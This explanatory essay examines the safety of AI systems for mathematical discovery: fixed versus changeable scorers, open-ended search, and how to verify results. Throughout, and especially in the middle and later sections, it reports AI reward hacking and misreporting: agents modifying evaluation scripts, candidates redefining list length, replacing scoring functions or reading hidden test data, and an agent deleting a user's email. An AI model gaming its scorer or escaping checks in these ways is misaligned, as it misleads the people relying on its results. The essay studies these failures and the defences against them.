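Examining every output before using it might make side effects and hidden aims matter less, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that it cannot make the most powerful systems safe. A system more capable than people would consider options they would not think of, and its outputs would act through a world that people only partly understand. He argues that people could foresee every effect of its plans only if the system were much weaker than they are in that area. He compares the problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. A system that understood its situation could also choose outputs that misled its inspectors.

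Yudkowsky's main claim is about "pivotal" acts, which are uses of AI drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. He holds that no output is both powerful enough for such an act and simple enough for people to check and then use safely.

Yudkowsky's argument does not fully apply to mathematics. People can check a 512-point cap set that they could never have found, and the calculation is the same however intelligent the finder is. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, and an exact test is similarly simple. But the test confirms only the property it was written for, not what will happen when people use the result, which he thinks people cannot foresee.

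It is also fair to reply that a discovery system can be useful without stopping dangerous AI elsewhere. A mathematician who wants a larger cap set still benefits from a checked one. Yudkowsky regards this sort of safety as beside the point, remarking that a sponge is very safe too, and the sceptic in the provability-oracle dialogue makes much the same complaint. Both may be right that checkable systems would leave the larger danger in place, but this does not show that the systems themselves are dangerous.

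People can also read the program that produced a result. FunSearch's programs were short enough for Romera-Paredes and colleagues to simplify one by hand into an explicit description of the 512-point set. An instruction to copy files would be easy to notice in a function that short. It would be harder to find in the longer, less readable search-mode programs that Georgiev and colleagues evolved. Mathematicians can throw such a program away and keep only the object it found, but by then the program has already run, and only the sandbox has limited what else it did.

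## The case that discovery needs goals the system can change

Developers can add a sandbox or a time limit to a discovery system without changing its scorer, but some researchers object to the fixed scorer itself. They argue that optimizing one fixed score will miss many important discoveries, so developers will eventually let systems change their own goals, and safety will have to come from other measures. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) makes the basic argument that a search cannot recover a property its evaluator does not measure.

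### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search away from it. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. A search can solve them only through "stepping stones", intermediate results that may look nothing like the goal and so score poorly.

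Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μᵢ is the ith nearest neighbour. People decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure distance.

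Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, and the distance between two robots as the square of the gap between their finishing places. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 2 metres scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, while one that reaches 6 metres scores (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. The location of the exit doesn't affect either score. As more robots finish in the corridor, new ones that stop there score lower, and the search moves elsewhere.

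The comparison runs used the same evolutionary algorithm but either rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit or selected them at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Runs per method | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

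On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, against 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and robots rewarded for closeness collected in them. (A later passage of the paper gives that method four successes instead of three, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

With two outer walls of the maze removed, novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal. Robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search therefore seems to need an environment that limits how many uninteresting things a candidate can do. Mathematics may be more like the open maze, since a program could print new but trivial sums forever.

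Woolley (2012) reached a similar conclusion with images. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without aiming at any particular result. When some of those pictures became the goals of an automatic search, the search could fail to find them, even though the same method had produced them before.

These experiments support a narrower claim than that discovery needs goals the system can change. In FunSearch, the score determined both which programs the proposer built on and which result people kept. Novelty search changes only the first of these. Lehman and Stanley still applied a fixed test to every robot, whether it had finished within five units of the exit, and they also fixed the measure of novelty in advance. A mathematical system could likewise build on unusual programs but accept only programs that pass an exact test. Its results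 would be as bounded as FunSearch's, although its effects on the computer might not be. If novelty were measured partly by what a program did to the computer, the search would reward new side effects.

### Open-endedness

A broader argument comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer, who sees a series of "artifacts" and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

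- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning would find later outputs increasingly hard to predict, and learnability means that an observer who kept watching would get better at predicting them. Random static on a television fails the novelty condition, because a viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

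Hughes and colleagues argue that people and societies accumulate knowledge through this kind of invention, so an AI that outperformed everyone at a wide range of tasks would have to be capable of it too. They doubt that training on a fixed collection of data would be enough, because an observer could eventually learn everything in it and people seldom record in full how an idea developed. The system would need to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to limits in the tasks and in the size of its neural network.

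Some of their other examples show that an open-ended system can have a fixed goal. They count the Go-playing program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from, yet the rules for winning at Go never changed. They also list FunSearch's mathematical results among the achievements of open-ended systems. They object that both programs are narrow.

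The case for changeable goals therefore depends on how much of mathematics the system is meant to explore. A proof checker is unusually broad for a fixed scorer, since it can accept proofs from any area of mathematics that people have formalised. But it can't identify which theorems are worth proving, so a person or another program has to judge which are interesting. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics could get lost in obscure theorems.

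### Safety when the goal can change

Supporters of open-ended search have also written about its dangers. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what a designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. FunSearch's designers hoped for large cap sets and rewarded them. In an open-ended search, the reward can differ greatly from what the designer hopes for. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which led to human intelligence, and humans then used birth control to avoid reproducing. Because the designer of such a search controls the result only indirectly, the work is more like regulating an economy than making a product.

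Much safety research tries to keep an AI's aims close to the ones its designers specify, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this gap is entirely bad. They point out that art, justice and most other things people value came from pursuing more than reproduction. But an AI with similar freedom might also develop aims that people would hate, and the paper offers few confident recommendations. Its evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecology and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

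They propose measuring how controllable such searches are while the stakes are low. One experiment would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies ended up in similar places, designers could at least predict roughly where a search was heading. Another would use a search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall.

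Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* why a single safety test would not be enough. A test might accept an artifact if the harm an observer expects from it at the time is no more than some threshold. A system can produce an artifact that passes this test and later produce a stranger one that exceeds the threshold. They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third, though they illustrate this trade-off without proving it.

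They suggest several protections:

- Cheap monitors check every artifact and pass doubtful ones to more capable monitors or to people.
- A budget limits how complex each artifact can be, or how much it can differ from the last.
- The search stays close to behaviour already known to be safe.
- Some rules hold whatever else changes.
- Safety tests and overseers develop along with the system.

Their argument is stronger for systems that act in the world than for mathematics. An unpredictable artifact need not be harmful, and being surprising does not make a proof less valid. In one of their examples, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's email after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation first. This was a failure of control, but an agent with a fixed goal could lose an instruction in the same way.

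Several of these protections also bring back fixed limits, because a permanent rule or a cap on novelty works only if the system cannot rewrite it. Where rules are hard to state exactly, Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk, which would make safety depend on a judge model. They therefore disagree with supporters of fixed scorers partly about which parts of the system should stay fixed.

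Hughes and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument. If people stopped understanding a system's artifacts, they could no longer learn from them, so by definition the system would no longer be open-ended for those people. Developers who want a useful system therefore have a reason to keep it understandable. But the system could keep running after people stopped understanding it, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a superhuman AI's work might still be open-ended for the AI itself.

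### Competition

Even if fixed scorers were safer, competition might push people to give them up. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs, which act without waiting for people.

One reason to let the system change its goals is speed. If people's work takes up a fraction h of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Likewise, if a researcher spends a day revising the scorer after each day-long run, even instantaneous runs would only double the pace of discovery. A rival who let the system revise its own scorer would not face this limit.

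Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what experiment to try next. An agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

This second reason favours more capable proposers, but it doesn't require letting them control the scorer. AlphaProof Nexus already combines agents with a fixed proof checker. The argument from speed challenges human control of the scorer more directly, but its strength depends on how good the system's own scorers are, since a faster search with a worse scorer may only produce wrong results sooner. Gwern replies that a large enough gain in speed can justify replacing people with a system that is worse in other respects, but accepts that regulation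 and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

Investors have already backed the idea. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to build self-improving AI with open-ended algorithms, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, who worked with Hughes on the definition of open-endedness, and Jeff Clune, who wrote the 2020 safety paper with Ecoffet and Lehman. In GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, one of the company's investors describes a system that would write its own benchmarks. The company had published no technical results when it announced the funding, so the investment is evidence of commercial pressure but not evidence that the method works.

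### Revising the scorer between runs

The simplest reply to this case is that systems with fixed scorers have made real discoveries. FunSearch found a 512-point cap set, AlphaEvolve found a faster matrix multiplication algorithm, and AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems, all without being able to alter their scorers. We can't tell from this record what such systems have missed, but it rules out the strongest version of the case, that discovery is impossible unless the system can change its goals.

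People can also change a scorer without giving the system control of it. Du, Yu and colleagues found good evidence that scorers need revising in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025). With fixed objectives, their search for antibiotics produced molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs by other measures. Changing the objectives between rounds gave a better balance between activity and those other measures. This worked both when the system chose the new objectives alone and when scientists helped choose them.

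*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) compared fixed and changing scores more directly. Its system searched for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Each program was rated by the largest puzzle size, in variables, at which it solved more than half of its test puzzles within a set budget. Every run started from a program that could handle 453 variables. With a fixed, expert-supplied score, one run reached 2,560 variables and another stopped at 640. A run in which language models kept adding new scores reached 1,280. The run that reached 2,560 also produced the fastest program in the study, but a poorly chosen fixed score produced no progress.

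Two runs are too few to show which approach is better on average, but they do show that a good fixed score can beat a changing one and that luck matters a great deal. The expert's score also ranked one program second although nobody had tested that program on puzzles of more than 320 variables, a flaw that a person could have corrected between runs. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents cheat by modifying the scripts that evaluated them.

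AlphaEvolve's scientific users spent many months revising scorers by hand. A compromise would let the system draft a new scorer between runs and require a person to approve it. Approving a scorer takes less time than writing one, but Gwern warns that people check a system's answers less carefully as they come to trust it. A researcher with hundreds of drafts to approve might soon read very few of them.

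## Whether a high score means a real mathematical result

The case for relying on a fixed scorer assumes that a high score means a real result. That assumption can fail if the scorer measures something other than what its author wanted, which calls for a better test. It can also fail if the candidate interferes with the scorer as it runs, so the scorer needs better security as well.

Searching makes both failures more likely to matter. Suppose a scorer has a flaw that gives a top score to one worthless candidate in every 100,000. A person who submitted one candidate would almost never trigger the flaw. A search that made a million proposals, as FunSearch did for each result, would produce about ten such candidates, and the search rule would give them to the proposer as examples to build on.

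### Tests that leave gaps

Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere, and the scorer tests it only at multiples of 0.1. The function

f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.5

passes. At every multiple of 0.1 the cosine equals 1, so f equals 0.5. At x = 0.05 the cosine equals −1, and f is −1.5. The function is negative over two thirds of the line, but none of the test points falls there.

Such a function can also outscore every valid candidate. Suppose the scorer rewards a low average value between 0 and 1. A function that is positive everywhere has a positive average, but f averages −0.5. Selecting by score would therefore favour functions that dip below zero between the test points.

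Testing at multiples of 0.05 would catch this function but not cos(40πx) − 0.5, and every finer grid has a similar counterexample. A better repair also uses a limit on the function's slope. If the test points are h apart, every point between them lies within h/2 of a test point. If the slope also never exceeds L in size, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 over that distance. So if the scorer requires a value above Lh/2 at each test point, passing proves that the function is positive between them too. For f, the steepest slope is 20π, about 62.8, and h is 0.1, so the required value is about 3.14. f reaches only 0.5, so it fails. This repair needs a proved limit on the slope, and it will reject some functions that are positive.

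Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem when testing AlphaEvolve and called it the "cheating phenomenon". They saw a milder version when they asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction of Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. They scored its programs by the size of the sets over a wide range of primes. AlphaEvolve slightly beat the published construction, but it used small tricks that happened to work well for small primes. The improvement was real for the primes they tested, but it is of little use to someone who wants a construction for all primes.

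A scorer that compares decimal digits can also accept a wrong answer. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so a scorer that compared only ten decimal places would accept 262,537,412,640,768,744 as its exact value. HorizonMath, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, accepts an exact formula for a constant if the formula matches a high-precision value. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that HorizonMath's makers describe these formulas as conjectures until somebody proves them. HorizonMath also uses a judge model to reject answers that only write out the digits.

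Epoch AI also lets some of the programs that check its open problems provide strong numerical evidence instead of proof. Scorers can also miss correct solutions. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

### Partial credit

Some gaps between the score and the goal are deliberate, because a smoother score gives the search more to build on. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends giving a score of 0.8 to a program that passes four tests out of five. Even for an absolute constraint, it recommends a penalty that shrinks as the candidate gets closer to meeting it. To discourage reward hacking, it suggests a penalty of 10,000 or more for programs that fail verification, and it advises users to calculate scores with ordinary code instead of a language model.

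The size of a penalty can decide whether the highest score belongs to a valid solution. In the two-dimensional cap set problem, the largest valid set has 4 points. A scorer might award 1 for each point and subtract w for each triple that sums to zero. The full grid has 9 points and 12 such triples, so it scores 9 − 12w. If w is 0.1, the full grid scores 7.8, nearly twice as much as the best cap set.

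If w is 1, no set can score more than 4, because deleting one point from each bad triple leaves a real cap set with at least as many points as the original set's score. This version gives partial credit without changing the best possible score. Few problems have such a guarantee, but people can get much of the benefit by using partial credit only to guide the search and checking the final candidate with an exact test.

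Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve face the same choice. One wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional planes) as possible, but the search stalled because the scorer gave no credit for near misses. In a discussion reproduced in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of AlphaEvolve's users, the mathematician considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges but warned that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through imperfect arrangements while still favouring complete ones.

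### A study of 11 mathematicians

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is the most detailed account of how often experts encounter reward hacking. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 11 faculty members and senior researchers in mathematics from universities in the US and Europe. Some were skilled programmers and others rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each could use AlphaEvolve freely on problems they chose.

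Over three months, participants set up more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and some of their discoveries led to published papers. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks of use. They also analysed messages from a shared discussion channel and the records of every experiment.

Reward hacking was a frequent problem, although AlphaEvolve could not modify the scorer. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. Participants learned to start with a short trial run, watch how the search exploited the scorer, correct the scorer, and restart the search. They ran multi-day experiments only after a series of these trials.

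The researchers had also built a critique agent, a language model that checked each new experiment for known kinds of reward hacking before it started. It caught many common mistakes, but new hacks still appeared during the searches. The researchers had based the agent's instructions on hacks they had already seen, which may be why it missed others.

This is good evidence that reward hacking is common even when experts write the scorers and the system's designers help them. The study doesn't give a count of hacks, so it doesn't show what proportion of high scores were false. It also didn't compare experiments with and without the critique agent. The participants had no strict limits on computing. Mathematicians with less computing power might not be able to do as many trial runs, and might be more inclined to accept the first good score.

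### Valid answers that explain nothing

A scorer can score a candidate correctly without measuring what a mathematician wanted from it. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, ran into this problem when they used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for bijections. A bijection pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another. Mathematicians value a bijection when its rule explains why the two sets have the same size.

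All three of their problems involved Dyck paths. A Dyck path runs from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner, moving only north or east, without dropping below the diagonal. A four-by-four grid has 14 of them. The scorer averaged three fractions:

- the share of the target set that the program reached
- the share of its outputs that were distinct
- the share of its outputs that belonged to the target set

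A judge model then contributed a separate score. In one search, the best program reached 13 of the 14 members of the target set. Its three fractions average (13/14 + 13/14 + 1)/3, or about 0.95, but it is not a bijection, and none of the searches on that problem found one.

Other programs reached a perfect score by listing every member of both sets and pairing them in order. These pairings are real bijections, so the scores were correct. But the same method works for any two lists of equal length and explains nothing about either set.

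Brown and colleagues told the proposer not to list all the members and told the judge model to give zero to programs that did. That stopped this trick, but another soon appeared on an unsolved problem, where they wanted a rule that exchanges two measurements of a Dyck path, called area and bounce. OpenEvolve produced a program that measured a path's area and then searched for another path with a matching bounce. The program received a nearly perfect score, but a mathematician would reject it immediately because it searches for a path instead of giving a rule.

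The judge model was also inconsistent. When Brown and colleagues had it grade the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the entire range. Giving these scores a lot of weight let chance misdirect the search, but with little weight, programs that used tricks kept their high scores. They concluded that judge models would work better as filters that remove obvious cheating, and that an expert should regularly inspect the best programs. OpenEvolve found one of the three bijections, which mathematicians already knew.

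### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof checker avoids the gaps in numerical tests, but people can still give it a statement that does not say what they meant.

A single word in a formal statement can determine whether proving it is a real mathematical result. Rao (2025), in *Erdős Problem 288*, asked other contributors for help translating one of Erdős's suggestions into Lean. The suggestion was that there are only finitely many ways to choose k intervals so that the reciprocals of all the whole numbers in them add up to a whole number. Rao was unsure whether this meant "for every k" or "for some k". If it means "for some k", and k can be 0, the proof is trivial, because there is at most one way to choose no intervals. The kernel would accept that proof even though it doesn't answer the question Erdős had in mind.

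The best-known case is Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of it in Lean. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to check that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, then confirmed that the proof was correct but explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one in the original paper.

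The mistake probably arose before anyone translated the problem into Lean. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who used Aristotle on the problem, believed that the formal statement was faithful to the website's wording and somewhat stronger. Terence Tao said that Erdős himself had left out a key condition, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Without that condition, the conjecture follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

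Brown's criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that begins with 1. If each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) meet this condition. Nobody had noticed the connection to problem 124 until Aristotle found its proof, so the system revealed something useful about the problem, even though it did not solve the version that interested mathematicians most.

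Differences of this kind also affect counts of solved problems, even when every proof is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the nine formal Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to only seven problems, four of which it unambiguously solved. The website marks a fifth as solved, but one part depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The system disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, while a third remains open. The last two problems are still open, because the system settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

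Many of these statements come from Formal Conjectures, a Lean library of unsolved problems. The library's page, Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, warns that statements formalised without proofs may be inaccurate. Writing a proof often exposes a mistake in the statement, for example when the proof turns out to be far too easy, but nobody has yet proved an open conjecture, so this check is missing.

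Automatic provers can do part of that missing check. Joseph Myers, another contributor to the discussion of problem 124, suggested running an AI on every statement in Formal Conjectures and reporting the misformalised statements it exposed, along with its successes and failures. An unexpectedly short proof would be reason to reread the statement, but a person would still have to decide whether the statement was misformalised or the problem was easier than people had thought.

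For their own test of AI systems, Adamczewski and Bloom used 50 formal statements from the library and another 18 produced by an automatic pipeline. Bloom checked that each of those 18 represented the original problem. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one he thought best captured the spirit of the problem. This choice needs mathematical judgement, and another expert might reasonably choose differently.

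### Candidates that interfere with the scorer

One of the 11 mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study described a hack in which the system created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define a new type of list and set what length it returns. If a cap set scorer used that length to count points, a candidate with four points could be counted as having a thousand. The hack would work without any change to the scorer, because the scorer would run part of the candidate's code whenever it counted the points. The scorer could avoid this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them itself.

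Submissions could also interfere with checking in Lean, because compiling a Lean file can run code in it, and that code could try to change the verdict. A submission could also redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conjecture itself as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these attacks with Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, requires the statement and all the definitions behind it to match a trusted copy, and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

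The AI works in a separate container, and only the text of its proof leaves that container. The AI could alter its own copy of Lean, but this would not affect the final check. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a proof of a false statement, which is one reason to use several checkers.

Scorers outside Lean often have weaker protection. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) describe faults they found in earlier research's scorers while building a discovery system. The table shows the effect of some faults. The two load-balancing rows use different measures, so only scores within a row are comparable.

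| Task | What the candidate did | Inflated score | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a noisy signal | Returned two values instead of a full signal | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| Cleaning up a noisy signal | Replaced a function that the scorer used | 200,000,000 | 0.7948 |
| Reordering a data table | Discarded the table and repeated one long row | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Balancing computer workloads | Read the hidden test data | 0.44 | 0.25 |
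| Balancing computer workloads | Reused answers that earlier candidates had printed | 0.201 | 0.153 |

Farahbakhsh and colleagues divide the faults into three kinds. Some scorers did not check that an output was a valid answer to the task. The table-ordering scorer, for instance, rewarded repetition between neighbouring rows but never checked that the rows came from the original table. Other scorers ran the candidate's code in the same process that calculated the score, so the candidate could replace the scoring functions or print a false result. Finally, some leaked information that the candidate was supposed to predict.

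The leaks show that a scorer is difficult to isolate. AgentDiscover gives control of the search to a coding agent, which works in a sandbox without access to the scorer. In the workload task, the agent could not read the hidden data, but the programs it submitted could when they ran. A filter that blocked certain words in the code did not help, because a program can assemble a file's name from smaller pieces. Submitted programs also printed the data they received during scoring. The system returned this output to the agent as feedback, and later programs contained the correct answers.

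To fix these faults, the scorer now checks the output, including its length and contents, against trusted data. The candidate runs separately with only public information and can return only a proposed solution in an expected format, which another process scores. The system no longer shows the agent the candidate's printed output or error messages.

These repairs did not make every score meaningful. In the signal task, the scorer rewards smoothness, so it penalises the true signal for its natural ups and downs. A perfect reconstruction would score 0.727. After the repairs, all five systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared scored higher, from 0.7286 to 0.7948. The researchers kept the scoring formula so that they could compare their results with earlier work, but a higher score can mean a worse reconstruction, and isolation would not correct this.

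Most of the affected tasks are not pure mathematics. The main exception is the third autocorrelation inequality, a problem about how large certain combinations of a function with itself must be. Its scorer ran the candidate's code in the same process as its own, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues do not report an inflated score for it. They describe the faults they encountered and did not attempt a complete audit. Their work is strong evidence that published scorers can be insecure, but much weaker evidence about how many mathematical results are false.

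### Searches with and without protection

An experiment in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much protecting the scorer matters. In their system, AEvo, one AI agent revises how another searches. A protective layer, called a harness, isolates the scorer and records every candidate. They tested AEvo on the task of making a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor.

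The full system avoided reward hacking and reduced the program to 1,138 steps. Of three runs without the harness, one reached a valid result of 1,167 steps, but the other two hacked the reward and produced no valid result. Three further runs kept the harness but left out the agent's written guidance. None of these hacked the reward, but their best result was only 1,407 steps.

With only three unprotected runs, the results are statistically consistent with a true rate of reward hacking without protection anywhere from about 9% to 99%. None of the four protected runs listed in the results hacked the reward. But if the harness made no difference and exactly two of the seven runs were going to hack the reward, both would be among the three unprotected runs by chance one time in seven. The harness also organised the search history, so removing it changed more than the scorer's security. The experiment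 supports isolation, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference isolation caused.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) covers a larger set of candidates. The task was to fit 26 circles inside a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A second AI agent removed candidates that seemed to exploit the scorer. It flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's. Each setting had only two runs.

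Without this inspection, the stronger model produced scores above 10 billion. Simple geometry shows that these scores were impossible. The circles do not overlap, so their total area is at most 1. If the radii are r₁ to r₂₆, this means that

π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

The square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, so the sum of the radii cannot exceed √(26/π), about 2.88. In the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3. The best remaining score was 2.63599, equal to the best score from the inspected runs.

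A limit like this catches only careless hacks. The best human result was 2.634, so a hack that scored 2.7 would pass the test and look like a major discovery. The inspecting agent might also miss it, since it used the weaker model and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong. For this problem, the scorer can easily check the result directly by taking the centres and radii as plain numbers, checking that each circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and adding up the radii itself.

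Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack scorers more often. Their results are consistent with this, but they compared only two models on one task. The stronger model may have been better at finding flaws, more inclined to use them, or both. People may need to recheck a scorer that seemed secure with one model when they switch to a more capable one.

### What still needs a person

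For a finite object such as a cap set, exact tests and isolation can remove nearly all of these problems. People can write the object down as plain numbers and check it on another computer with a short program of their own. A hack that depended on a special list, a false printed score or a stolen file would fail this check. The check takes much less computation than the search, so there is little reason to omit it. For a formal proof, Comparator provides similar protection once people have settled on the statement to be proved.

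A final check can reject a hack, but if the hack reached the top of the archive early on, the proposer may already have spent days refining it. Researchers in the AlphaEvolve study therefore checked their experiments during the runs. They rarely read the programs, which could be more than a thousand lines long, and instead looked at pictures of the objects and at how the scores had changed. They also let some searches run longer to learn whether a promising result was an accident or part of a new strategy.

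Other failures remain because no exact test exists for what people want. A program that pairs two lists in order produces a valid bijection, and Aristotle's proof of the easier version of problem 124 is a valid proof. People could recognise what was missing only if they knew why the question was interesting. Once people notice a particular trick, they can often write a test for it, as Brown and colleagues did, but the next trick may be different.

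Checking a formal statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but its reviewers could compare the theorem with the version in Mathlib without reading them. They had to trust Mathlib's definitions, which many mathematicians had already used and examined. In new areas of mathematics, a conjecture may depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Somebody then has to write them, and a mistake in one can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

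## Whether optimising for a fixed score gives the system wider aims

Even when a scorer is exact and well protected, the system it grades can pursue something besides the task. The likelihood of this depends partly on what the system keeps from one attempt to the next, because an aim that arises during one attempt and leaves no trace cannot influence later ones. Systems with the same scorer can differ a lot in what they keep.

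In frozen search, such as FunSearch, the model's weights stay the same and a human-written rule determines the model's input. In agent-run search, the weights also stay the same, but the model chooses what to read, which experiments to run and what to record for later. In trained search, the scores change the weights during the search.

| Design | What lasts between attempts | Where an aim could reside | How people could remove it |
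|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen search | Scored programs | The original weights; code and comments in the archive | Replace the model or delete the programs |
| Agent-run search | Programs, notes and tools; the agent's reasoning, until its session ends | The original weights; the agent's plans and notes | Replace the model, or end the session and delete the notes |
| Trained search | Programs and updated weights | The original weights and the changes to them, which nobody can simply read | Discard the updated weights or replace the model |

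### Search run by an agent

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one or more agents work on a problem and keep their results in a shared folder. The folder holds past attempts with their scores, notes on what the agents have learned, and "skills", which are reusable instructions and scripts. The agents rarely communicate directly, but each can read what the others have written. The system periodically prompts an agent to take notes, turn them into skills, or reconsider its approach if its scores have stopped improving.

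Freeing the agent from a fixed search rule can make the search much more efficient. On the task of making a program run in fewer steps on a simulated processor, a single CORAL agent improved on its best score in 24 of 56 evaluations. OpenEvolve, which used the same model with a fixed search rule, did so in 12 of 363.

AgentDiscover, whose builders found insecure scorers in earlier research, divides its search into sessions. Each session starts a new agent with an empty context (the text a model can see as it works). The agent inherits a database of earlier ideas, candidates and lessons, and any tools that previous agents wrote. It can apply a standard search rule to the database, combine several rules or invent its own. When it gets stuck, or when rereading its long context becomes too expensive, it records a lesson and stops.

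AgentDiscover's instructions give the agent a target score and state that the purpose of the run is to beat that score. The agent may work towards the target for hours and change course when its scores level off. This is an aim in the ordinary sense, although people wrote it and it goes no further than the task, so Davis's comparison of AlphaEvolve to a desk calculator doesn't fit AgentDiscover. Bostrom's worry that a search might acquire extra computing power therefore applies to the agent. The sandbox and the limits on time and submissions block many ways of doing this, but they don't affect whether the agent would use one that remained open.

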